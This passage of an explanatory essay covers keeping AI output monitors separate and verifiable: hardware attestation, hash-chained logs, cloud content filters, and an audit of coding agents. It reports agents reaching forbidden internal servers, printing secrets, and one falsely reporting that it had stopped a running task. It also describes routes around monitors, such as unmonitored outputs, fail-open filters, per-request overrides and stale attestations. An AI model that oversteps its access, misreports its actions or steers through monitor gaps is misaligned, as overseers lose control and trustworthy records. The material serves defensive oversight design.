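2. The program receives the patient's question, obtains a draft from the chatbot, runs the monitor and returns an answer.
3. The program computes a second hash, this time of the question and the answer together.
4. The hardware puts both hashes in a document and signs it with a secret key that the supplier doesn't have.
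5. An app on the patient's phone checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the published program, and that the second hash matches the question and answer on the screen.

Without the signature, the supplier could forge the document. The app compares the measurement because the supplier could otherwise run a different program in a genuine enclave and still get a valid signature. The second hash prevents the supplier from attaching a genuine document to a different answer.

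The question belongs in the second hash because "Yes, that is safe" may be a correct answer to one question and a dangerous answer to another. Even so, the supplier could reuse an old document if a second patient asked exactly the same question. The app can prevent this by sending a new random number each time, which the hardware must include in what it signs.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

In March 2026, Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and described it in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A developer publishes a monitor together with a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware measures the wrapper and the monitor's code before the developer loads the agent. The developer can therefore prove, without revealing how the agent works, that a public monitor ran.

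Jin and colleagues simulated three ways of cheating:

| What the developer changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the monitor's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the signed document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | Hash of question and answer | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the system carries out its checks correctly. 100 successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, so the main reason to expect the system to catch other changes is the mathematics of hashes and signatures. None of the simulated attacks tried to get harmful text past an unaltered monitor.

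The monitors and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower in the enclave. In the test with a content-safety monitor, the agent took an average of 2.8 seconds to write a response, up from 2.1. Signing added a tenth of a second, and checking the signed document took five milliseconds. The hourly price of the machine rose about 18-fold, from $0.0104 to $0.192, mainly because the enclave needed much more memory. Running the machine all month would cost about $140 instead of $8. A hospital could easily afford that, but a hobbyist with a free chatbot might not be able to.

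The content-safety monitor, Llama Guard 3, found only 54% of the unsafe content in the test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A user could therefore have received unsafe content along with a valid proof that the monitor had run. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. They also point out that a dishonest developer can study the published monitor and find misleading answers that it will let through.

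The proof also did not cover the classifier itself, because the wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service. The hardware measured the code that sent the request, but if OpenRouter had used a weaker model, all three checks would still have passed. The hardware also did not measure the agent, which ran inside the enclave with the monitor. An agent that could execute commands there might bypass the monitor, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the developer.

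### Does attestation show that a monitor is read-only?

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. Suppose the published monitor contains a line that changes "every six hours" to "every two hours". The monitor makes the change before it computes the second hash, so the hash matches the altered answer and every check passes. Someone has to read the program to rule this out.

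*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a router that passes requests from agents to several model providers. An ordinary router's operator can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. AEGIS moves the code that carries the text into an enclave and leaves accounts and billing outside. The enclave code relays the text byte for byte and, at 851 lines, is short enough to read.

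Anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same program, and therefore the same measurement. Without this property, called a *reproducible build*, nobody could connect the measurement to readable code. AEGIS also requires the operator to record each version in a public log, so the operator can't show auditors one version and run another.

To test whether a code reviewer would notice a fault, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of the design's rules, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to review each version. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither reported a violation in the clean version. This is encouraging, but the test covered only ten known faults, and someone hiding a fault on purpose would make it harder to spot. Xie and colleagues leave to future work a machine-checked proof that the relay leaks nothing.

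AEGIS has no monitor, but the hospital's supplier could build a gate the same way and keep it separate from the monitor. An inspector would then need to read only the gate's code to know that the monitor can't edit outputs.

The supplier could also let patients compare hashes before and after the gate, as the hospital's engineers can, without anyone having to read the gate's code. If the generator ran in its own enclave, the hardware could sign a hash of each draft, and the patient's app could check that hash against the text on the screen.

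This evidence applies only to answers that come with a signed document. If a developer connects the read-aloud feature directly to the generator, its answers have no document, and the documents for other answers don't reveal the omission. If an app accepts answers without a document, the supplier can avoid every check by leaving the documents out.

A signature over a complete answer comes too late for a patient who is already reading, as does a hash sent at the end of a stream. AEGIS checks the enclave's identity before the client sends anything, and the encrypted connection then protects each chunk as it arrives. This adds about six milliseconds to a small request, while the model's reply takes about a second.

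### KNOX attests each decision

An agent needs more than one proof per answer, because it may do harm several steps before it reports back. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) describes a system that attests the steps. The system is for regulators who want to test a company's AI before its release, as the EU's AI Act provides, while the company keeps its model's weights secret.

As in CaMeL, the model that plans the task never reads outside data. It lists the exact tool calls in advance, a second model carries them out, and the monitor blocks any call that differs from the next one on the list. KNOX produces signed records of:

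- the policy and the request it came from
- each model call, with hashes of the model's weights, its input and its output
- each of the monitor's decisions, with the proposed action, the expected action, the rules applied and the verdict.

The hash of the weights lets a regulator confirm which model made a judgement and test that model separately, which closes the gap that Llama Guard left in Proof-of-Guardrail. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the enclave has to include these too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how a verifier combines signed statements from the main processor and the GPU, while the hardware encrypts the connection between the two processors.

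In tests with simulated tools, KNOX's exact-match rule blocked every unplanned call and no planned one, a result that follows almost directly from the rule. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether disclosures comply with privacy law. This judge stopped every unlawful disclosure with two of the three agents tested, but only 81.8% with the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The signed records show which judge reached each verdict, even when the verdict was wrong.

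Attestation in KNOX added less than 1% to the running time. The hardware takes about 4 milliseconds to sign, so KNOX has it certify a key created inside the enclave, and that key signs each run's record in about 0.1 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues measured only the time KNOX adds to models already running in an enclave, so the 1% is not comparable with the 25% to 38% for Proof-of-Guardrail.

The monitor can't observe what happens inside a tool. In a test of 100 cases of forbidden requests to the operating system, the monitor alone prevented 74%. It stopped every request that passed through it, but only 48% of those made from inside a tool were prevented without further protection. Restrictions in the operating system stopped the rest. The hardware's statement directly shows only that the policy required these restrictions, not that anyone installed them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge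 this, although they write elsewhere that a verifier can confirm that the operating system enforced the policy.

### How a hash chain protects a log

KNOX links its records in a *hash chain*, in which each entry's value depends on all the entries before it. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*, its chain value is

*c*ᵢ = Hash(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ).

Suppose the hospital's gate logs three decisions, and someone later changes the second from "withhold" to "release" to hide a wrong dose. The four-character values in the table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

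| Entry | Original record | Original chain value | Chain value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paracetamol answer: release | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| 2 | Answer with a wrong dose: withhold | 21c9 | b806 |
| 3 | Visiting hours: release | e05b | 4d17 |

An auditor who has kept the value e05b recomputes the chain from the altered log, gets 4d17, and knows that someone has tampered with the log. Deleting the second entry or swapping two entries would also change the last value.

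But anyone who can rewrite the log can also recompute the chain. If the auditor has no trustworthy copy of e05b, the supplier can present the altered log with 4d17 as its last value, and every value will match. The supplier could also delete the third entry and present the first two as the complete log. KNOX therefore includes the last value in the document that the hardware signs. If a log is consistent but has no such signature, the verifier treats the run as unfinished.

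A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Suppose the read-aloud feature speaks a fourth answer that never passed through the gate. The log still has three entries and ends in e05b, so it passes every check. Requests made from inside a tool in KNOX can be missing from its log for the same reason. To find such gaps, the hospital needs a record from another source. For example, it could compare the number of "release" entries with the number of answers that patients' phones received.

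Whole runs can be missing too. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release. But if the operator pauses a run at the wrong moment or the machine crashes, KNOX discards that run and its unfinished records. A company could stop the runs that were going badly and submit the others, each with a valid chain. A regulator could prevent this by numbering the test runs in advance and counting every missing one as a failure.

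### Who offers attested inference

In the spring of 2026, a hospital renting a leading model could have obtained little of this cryptographic evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to oversee AI systems in use, four of which concern cryptographic evidence. The ratings are based on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 22.

| Kind of evidence | Ansari's rating | What the four companies offered |
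|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | Two to three years away | Google and Amazon rented out enclaves, but no company attested the models behind its API |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | Five to ten years away | Nothing |
| Signed certificate for each output, covering the input, model and enclave | Five to ten years away | Nothing |
| Signatures on tool calls and reasoning | Available | Anthropic and Google signed some of this material |

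A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the model's weights or its input. Producing one requires no special hardware but takes a lot of computation. In 2026, a single machine could prove only about one to three tokens a second, even for small language models.

The signatures in the last row let the company's own servers recognise reasoning or tool calls that a customer sends back, but they don't let anyone else verify which model produced them. Ansari argues that the technology for attested inference already exists and that companies' product decisions are holding it back.

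Some smaller providers already offer it. Phala's *Confidential AI API* documentation describes a service that creates a signing key inside an enclave, has the hardware attest the key, and signs every result with it. In September 2026, Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, its service for running models for business customers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models so independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

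Google announced the TPU 8tx in November 2026. IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026) reports that AMD, which makes the system's main processors, calls it the first cloud system of its type with hardware-enforced protection for data in use. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remained unpublished and that Google's documentation still ruled out attaching the TPUs to its protected virtual machines.

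Customers should test services that advertise attested inference. The website *Is private inference real yet?* runs live checks on such services, and some of the models it checked returned no attestation. The site warns that even a passing result doesn't guarantee end-to-end privacy.

These services mainly promise that the provider can't read a customer's data. Their attestations are evidence about a monitor only if the monitor is part of the software that the hardware measures. A hospital that needs such evidence could run an open model itself and put its gate in the same enclave. *OpenPcc* (2026) offers an open-source framework for running models this way on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The framework's own steps add less than 10% to the GPU's computing time.

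### When the hardware is the weak point

Attestation replaces trust in the supplier with trust in whoever controls the signing key. That is Amazon for Proof-of-Guardrail, which ran on Amazon's cloud, and Intel and NVIDIA for KNOX. If an attacker extracts a key from the hardware, documents forged with it carry valid signatures. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from the signature that the key was stolen.

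In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that someone who controls a server with AMD's EPYC Milan processor could forge its attestation reports using software alone. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and issued a security brief. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on the Milan generation, so a hospital can reduce the risk by refusing reports from those processors.

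Researchers have also broken enclaves by tampering with the hardware. KNOX's guarantees exclude such attacks, as do those of *PAL*M* (2026), a related system for attesting facts about large models. This exclusion matters more when the supplier owns the server, because the people with a motive to fake the evidence can then open the case. The supplier's staff can't easily reach the hardware of a server rented in a large company's data centre.

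Even sound hardware can produce a valid attestation for the wrong program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of an attestation depends partly on whether the list of approved measurements is up to date. Suppose the hospital discovers that version 3 of the gate fails to check answers that give doses in teaspoons before releasing them, and the supplier fixes this in version 4. Until the hospital removes version 3 from the list in its patients' apps, the supplier can keep running the faulty version and still send valid proofs.

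## Deployed systems and the upkeep of separation

Most organisations rent an output filter from the company that hosts their model. Few hospitals, for example, would build their own enclave. The filter's settings, which someone may have chosen or left at their defaults, determine whether it can block or change an answer.

### What three cloud filters do

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all offer classifiers that check a model's answers for hate speech, violence, personal data and similar categories. A wrong dose of paracetamol falls into none of these, so a hospital would still need its own dose check. The classifiers differ most in what they do after they detect such content.

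AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions. The filter can block the text and show a message instead, mask personal details by replacing them with tags such as {NAME}, or only report what it found. Masking works only for sensitive information, and a hospital that wants a read-only gate has to leave masking off.

Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that its filter, Model Armor, may produce a masked version of an answer but never returns that version to the platform. The filter either blocks the original or lets it through, so this integration is read-only by design. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the product can redact text in other uses. The project-wide setting only inspects by default, so if an operator runs the standard command with no other changes, Model Armor detects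 problems but doesn't block the output.

Azure's filter blocks content by default, starting at medium severity. Customers need Microsoft's approval to make the filter only annotate a model's answers, and that option isn't available for agents. Microsoft lists a "redacted" flag among the results for personal data, so Azure can apparently mask text too.

The companies revise their documentation without much notice, so the last row of the table dates each version.

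| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only detects | "Detect" mode | "Annotate only", with approval | "Inspect only", the project-wide default |
| Blocks | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes, if the customer selects it |
| Masks | Personal details only | Apparently, for personal data | Not in this integration |
| Streamed text | Checked first by default; an optional mode releases it first | Checked first by default; an optional mode releases it first | The integration doesn't support streaming |
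| Filter unavailable | Not stated in the guides to actions and streaming | Answer goes out unfiltered, with an error flag | Answer goes out unfiltered |
| Date of documentation | April 9, 2026 (actions); April 26, 2026 (streaming) | November 17, 2025 (failures, approval); April 9, 2026 (streaming); May 26, 2026 (redaction); June 6, 2026 (agents) | October 2, 2026 (actions, failures); July 16, 2026 (streaming, from the testing company Promptfoo) |

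Amazon and Microsoft give customers the same choice for streamed answers. By default, the filter holds each piece of text until it has checked it. In the asynchronous mode, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the text goes out immediately and the filter cuts off the rest if it finds a violation. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so a 400-character answer about paracetamol could reach the patient's phone in full before any warning. Microsoft advises customers who use this mode to remove the text from the screen afterwards, and recommends the default for public chatbots in regulated industries.

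Even the default checks answers in pieces. Azure can also return part of a blocked answer when streaming is off, though Microsoft calls this rare. A hospital that has promised patients either a whole answer or none therefore needs its own buffer in front of any of these filters.

When Google's filter blocks a prompt, its message names the categories that the prompt violated. Passing this message to the generator would reveal more than a bare refusal would, so the hospital's software should replace it with the standard notice.

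### When the filter is down

Azure and Google both fail open. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with status code 200, which ordinarily means success, and the response contains the error message "The contents are not filtered". This is a settled policy. Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the same behaviour in October 2024.

Google Cloud skips the check and lets the chatbot continue if Model Armor is missing from the region, can't be reached or has an internal error. But the request fails if the customer specifies a settings template that the region lacks. Both companies seem to have put availability first.

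The hospital can still get a gate that fails closed by adding its own, which releases an answer only on an explicit verdict. Looking for a block signal isn't enough. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* notes that in Google's integration, the filter may never have checked an answer that has no block signal. It recommends turning on logging and counting skipped checks separately from clean ones. Logs help afterwards, but to decide before release, the hospital would have to call Model Armor directly. Google Cloud classes Model Armor used that way as a detector, which leaves enforcement to the customer.

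Neither company's guide gives a failure rate, so the risk of failing open has to be estimated from assumed numbers. Suppose the filter works 99.9% of the time and the hospital's chatbot gives 300,000 answers a month. The filter would be down for about 43 minutes a month, and about 300 answers would go out unchecked. If 100 answers in a million break the policy, failing open would release one violation roughly every three years. That risk is small compared with the violations that a working filter misses, but it becomes large if an attacker can overload the filter or tell when it is down.

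Misconfiguration may be the more common problem, though the public evidence is thin. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) described setting a filter to block on a model that an agent used, then trying to trigger every category. The filter never reacted. This is a single unconfirmed user report from December 2025, with no established cause. One possible explanation is that an agent's own filter settings completely override those of its model, a rule Microsoft documents for the newer version of the service. Klymok noticed the failure only through deliberate testing, since a filter that never triggers looks the same to an ordinary user as a well-behaved model.

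### The audit of three coding agents

Documentation also has limits as evidence. In the October 2026 audit of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues first used documents and source code to work out how these agents enforce their restrictions, then ran 13 experiments covering 25 protective or control mechanisms. The experiments confirmed the analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and overturned it for two. The table of cloud filters above rests on documentation alone, so a hospital should test the rows it relies on.

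The audit used two main kinds of run. In scripted runs, a program replaced the model and issued a forbidden action to test whether the product would stop it. In the other kind, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions for all three products. If a script could cross a boundary but the model didn't, the product had relied on the model not to cross it.

| Boundary | What the product enforced | What the real model did |
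|---|---|---|
| Contacting an internal server | Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address in one tool but not in the shell; Codex CLI had no such tool | Reached it in 5 of 5 runs with Codex CLI, 1 of 5 with Gemini CLI, and never tried with Claude Code |
| Keeping another program's recent edit to a file | Only Claude Code's own file-writing tool checked | Kept the edit in all 99 valid runs |
| Keeping a secret held by another process out of the output | Nothing | Printed it in 5 of 5 runs with Codex CLI and 4 of 5 with Claude Code; masked it in every run with Gemini CLI |
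| Rejecting a false time supplied by a tool | Nothing | Accepted it in all 15 runs |

The result in the second row is good, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it. The model kept the edits because it happened to reread the file or add to the end, and another model might not. In the first row, the same model behaved differently across products, probably because each product gave it different instructions and tools. Someone who tested the model only in Claude Code might have concluded that it couldn't reach the internal server.

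Some boundaries held without relying on the model. Codex CLI used the operating system to confine the agent in its two stricter modes, and Claude Code asked for approval in the equivalent modes. Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI all resumed sessions without restoring the earlier permission mode. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, but not Codex CLI, also prevented a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts, from making its report appear to come from another source.

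Permissions and records were weaker. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so delegating a task never reduced the permissions it ran with. In the least restricted mode, every agent could edit its own settings file, though the audit didn't establish whether the product would adopt the change. All three products also loaded a forged entry in a saved session as if the user had written it. A hospital therefore needs a log that the agent can't write to, whether or not hardware attests the log, because it can't rely on the agent's own transcript as a record of what the agent did.

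Li and colleagues also measured false alarms by model-based monitors on a small set of harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30, and Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. The message for its one refusal said that the agent might try another tool, which is helpful only if the refusal was a false alarm.

The scripted results are the most reliable because they don't vary from run to run. With a real model, five out of five could still reflect a true rate as low as 57%. The audit also covered only one model, specific versions and unattended runs, and Li and colleagues chose mechanisms whose behavior couldn't be determined from documents. The proportions therefore don't describe agents in general.

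### Does 99% coverage fail over many actions?

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that a monitor with gaps is structurally inadequate for agents, however small the gaps. Suppose a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act. If each action has a 1% chance of going unseen, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions goes unseen is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

With a 1% gap per action, the chance of at least one uncovered action is 63% over 100 actions and 99.996% over 1,000. The arithmetic is right, and agents do take hundreds of actions in a long task, but the step from routes to actions is weak. Covering 99 routes out of 100 leaves a 1% gap per action only if the agent uses the uncovered route for 1% of its actions. The calculation also requires the agent to choose its route independently for each action.

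Gaps are rarely spread evenly. The hospital's read-aloud feature might carry 1% of all answers, but the same few patients use it every time, so the monitor checks none of their answers and all of everyone else's. Every pattern compared in the table, except the last, leaves 1% of actions unchecked on average.

| How the gap arises | Chance that 100 actions include an unseen one |
|---|---|
| Each action has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
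| One session in 100 runs entirely over an unmonitored route | 1% |
| The monitor skips every hundredth action | 100% |
| An attacker knows the unmonitored route and can steer the agent to it | Close to 100% |

In each of the first three rows, the expected number of unseen actions is one in 100. So the 63% figure can be far too high or far too low, and the hospital can't tell which from average coverage alone. Outages belong with the second row because they leave a whole stretch of actions unseen.

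An unseen action is also not necessarily harmful. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 prohibited actions and the monitor catches 90% of those it sees. With 99% coverage, it misses 99 of the 990 it sees, and another ten go unseen, so 109 get through. Full coverage would lower that to 100, preventing nine, whereas raising the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 95% would prevent about 50. The hospital can sensibly improve the monitor first if nobody is looking for the coverage gap and it can reverse the damage.

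That calculation no longer holds once somebody is looking for the gap. An attacker would send all 1,000 prohibited actions through it, and the monitor's accuracy would stop mattering. I think occasional gaps are tolerable when the failures are accidental and the harm can be undone, but not against an adversary or for an irreversible action such as emailing a patient's record to a stranger.

McCann's remedy is to build the system so that programs can only describe the effects they want, in a fixed format, and a single boundary carries out or refuses every request. This is complete mediation, though McCann uses a different term. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, reports that an action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds when it passed through such a boundary and 0.24 when it didn't, from 50 repetitions. Most existing agent software would need rebuilding to work this way. McCann thinks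 the property can't be added to a system after it is built, but *Kairos* suggests otherwise. Its virtual machine puts a boundary around an unmodified agent, at least for the effects that have to cross it.

The argument applies to actions but not to the content of text. McCann also accepts that a system with no gaps will enforce a bad policy perfectly.

### How separation decays

Ordinary maintenance can remove a gate's separation without anyone intending it, even if the gate passed every test on its first day.

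| What changes | How it happens at the hospital | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Output routes | A developer connects the read-aloud feature straight to the generator | Route inventory |
| Permissions | The monitor's account gains write access during a repair and keeps it | Permission tests |
| Models | The supplier replaces the generator or the monitor | Replay of a fixed test set |
| Thresholds | Someone raises a threshold to stop complaints | Versioned policy with two-person approval |
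| Exemptions | An engineer switches the gate to detection only during a busy night | Exemptions that expire |
| Reviewers | Nurses see hundreds of false alarms and start approving everything | Planted violations |

Commercial filters leave some routes unchecked from the start. Google's integration screens only one method of calling its models and doesn't read uploaded documents. Azure's filter doesn't apply to audio models such as Whisper. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock's filter doesn't check the blocks that contain a model's reasoning. Microsoft describes an agent whose incoming questions and final answers are checked for violence, but whose tool calls aren't because nobody configured the check for them.

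A route inventory lists every way that text or an action can leave the generator, who is responsible for it, and which gate covers it. A list made from memory will miss forgotten routes, so it is safer to block all connections from the generator except the one to the gate. A new read-aloud feature, for example, will then fail on its first day, and its developer will have to ask for a route. The hospital should also use the inventory to find and delete rules for things the system can no longer do. McCann calls such rules theater because they look like protection but no longer restrict anything.

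A test for changed permissions should use a script in place of the model, as the audit did. A test that asks the model to try something forbidden may pass only because the model declined, and then fail after the next update. The sub-agent result suggests testing the sub-agents as well as the main agent, since a permission granted to the main agent for one job reaches all of them.

**Updated models.** The hospital can keep several hundred past answers with agreed verdicts and run them through the monitor after every update. If the monitor is deterministic, any changed verdict results from the update rather than sampling noise, and someone can read the few that differ. Stored answers test only the monitor, so if the supplier replaces the generator, the hospital also has to run a fixed set of questions through the new model, which may phrase a wrong dose in a way unlike any the monitor has processed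 before. Suppliers can also change a filter without any action by the customer. Google's project-wide setting uses a filter version called "Stable" by default, and the version behind that label presumably changes from time to time.

Any fixed test set loses value as people adjust the monitor to pass it. The hospital should regularly add recent answers to the set and keep some hidden from the engineers.

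**Altered thresholds.** Even a careful engineer can set a threshold the wrong way, because vendors define the settings differently. On Bedrock, a filter strength of "high" is strict and blocks text even when the classifier has low confidence. On Azure, a threshold of "high" blocks only the most severe content, so it is the most lenient setting short of turning the filter off. Microsoft's June 2026 overview labels that setting "most restrictive", although its own description of what the setting flags implies the opposite. The November 2025 documentation describes it correctly. An engineer who moved the hospital from Bedrock to Azure and kept the setting at "high" would weaken the filter without realizing it.

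A versioned policy records each change, who made it and why, and a second person approves the change before it takes effect. The approval request should include the results of the replay, because the word "high" alone doesn't show the approver which answers the new threshold would release.

Approval of the central settings doesn't cover policy changes made in individual requests. In Azure, a line in a request can select a different filter configuration for that request, and Microsoft confirms that this configuration overrides the deployment's. A template named in a request also takes precedence over Google's "floor" settings. Any developer who can edit the request can therefore change the policy. The code that sends requests needs the same two-person approval as the central settings, and the log should record which policy version produced each verdict. Azure customers can also require minimum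 controls for all deployments in a subscription.

**Emergency exemptions.** Suppose a winter flu outbreak makes the monitor withhold hundreds of good answers on a Friday night, and an engineer switches it to detection only. That may well be the right decision, but by Monday everyone may have forgotten about it. An exemption should name the rule it suspends, cover as little traffic as possible, and end automatically after a day or so, returning the gate to blocking. The expiry should depend on a clock that the agent can't influence, because the audited agents readily accepted a false time from a tool.

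Some exemptions begin as technical advice. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the guide to a gateway product that calls Google's filter, recommends turning off Google's project-wide settings because they conflict with the gateway and fail with streamed responses. That may be sensible for traffic that passes through the gateway, but any other application in the same project would lose its minimum protection. The guide gives no date for turning the settings back on.

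**Tired reviewers.** A nurse who has approved 500 harmless answers in a row will probably approve the next one too. To measure how often nurses miss violations, the hospital can add known violations to the review queue. If nurses catch 14 of 20, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 86%. Because that range is so wide, the hospital should discuss one week's results with the nurses rather than discipline them. The software must keep a planted answer from reaching a patient even if the nurse approves it, and nothing in the text should reveal that it was planted.

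Planted violations reveal fatigue, but only fewer false alarms would cure it. Delay puts a similar pressure on engineers, and someone will eventually propose removing a few checks to save time. Microsoft estimates that each point at which its filter intervenes adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes ten tool calls, with checks on the question, every call, every tool reply and the final answer, would have 22 such points, adding about one to two seconds.

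How often to run these checks depends on how long the hospital can accept a broken gate. If a fault appears at a random time and tests run weekly, it lasts three and a half days on average. At 10,000 answers a day, that is 35,000 unchecked answers, including three or four violations at the rate assumed earlier. Daily tests reduce these averages to 5,000 answers and half a violation. Since most of these faults come from changes, it is better still to run the tests after every change, and also daily to catch unannounced changes.

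### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this upkeep a legal obligation, mainly for systems it classes as "high-risk". A chatbot that only gives visiting hours is unlikely to qualify, but one that advises on doses might, particularly if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and both its provider and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require the logs to show that a monitor checked each output, so a hospital could comply with a log that would be useless for finding a route by which outputs bypass the monitor.

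The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Under the Act, they should also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is close to the problem of the nurse and the 500 harmless answers. A stop button needs testing like any other control. In the audit by Li and colleagues, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task that was still running.

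After the sale, the provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. The hospital must monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks it finds. Replays and planted violations would supply much of the performance data.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. A hospital should confirm the dates in the amended law before planning around either pair.

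### What nuclear engineers require

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a limit, and it must keep working whatever the ordinary control computers do. In guidance revised in 2009, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out how digital safety systems may communicate with other equipment.

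A safety channel should not need information or resources from outside its own division to do its job. Communication should run on a separate processor, so that a flood of bad messages can't delay the processor that makes the safety decision. The safety processor should not wait for replies from outside or accept interruptions, and it should use only messages in a predefined format. A physical disconnection or a hardwired interlock should prevent anyone from changing its software while the system is operating.

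An output monitor can't fully meet the first requirement because the output it checks comes from the generator, whereas a reactor's protection system reads its own sensors. The hospital can come closest by having the monitor fetch the medication record itself and never accept a copy from the chatbot. The other requirements are easier to meet. The gate can pass drafts in a fixed format with a maximum length, run the monitor on computing capacity that the generator can't exhaust, and reject every policy change that arrives over the network the chatbot uses.

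Software teams would probably resist the interlock more than any other part, since they are used to updating a running system several times a day. But it would have prevented several of the failures above. If changing the monitor had required taking the chatbot out of service first, nobody could have weakened a threshold through a line in a request or left a repair account with write access.
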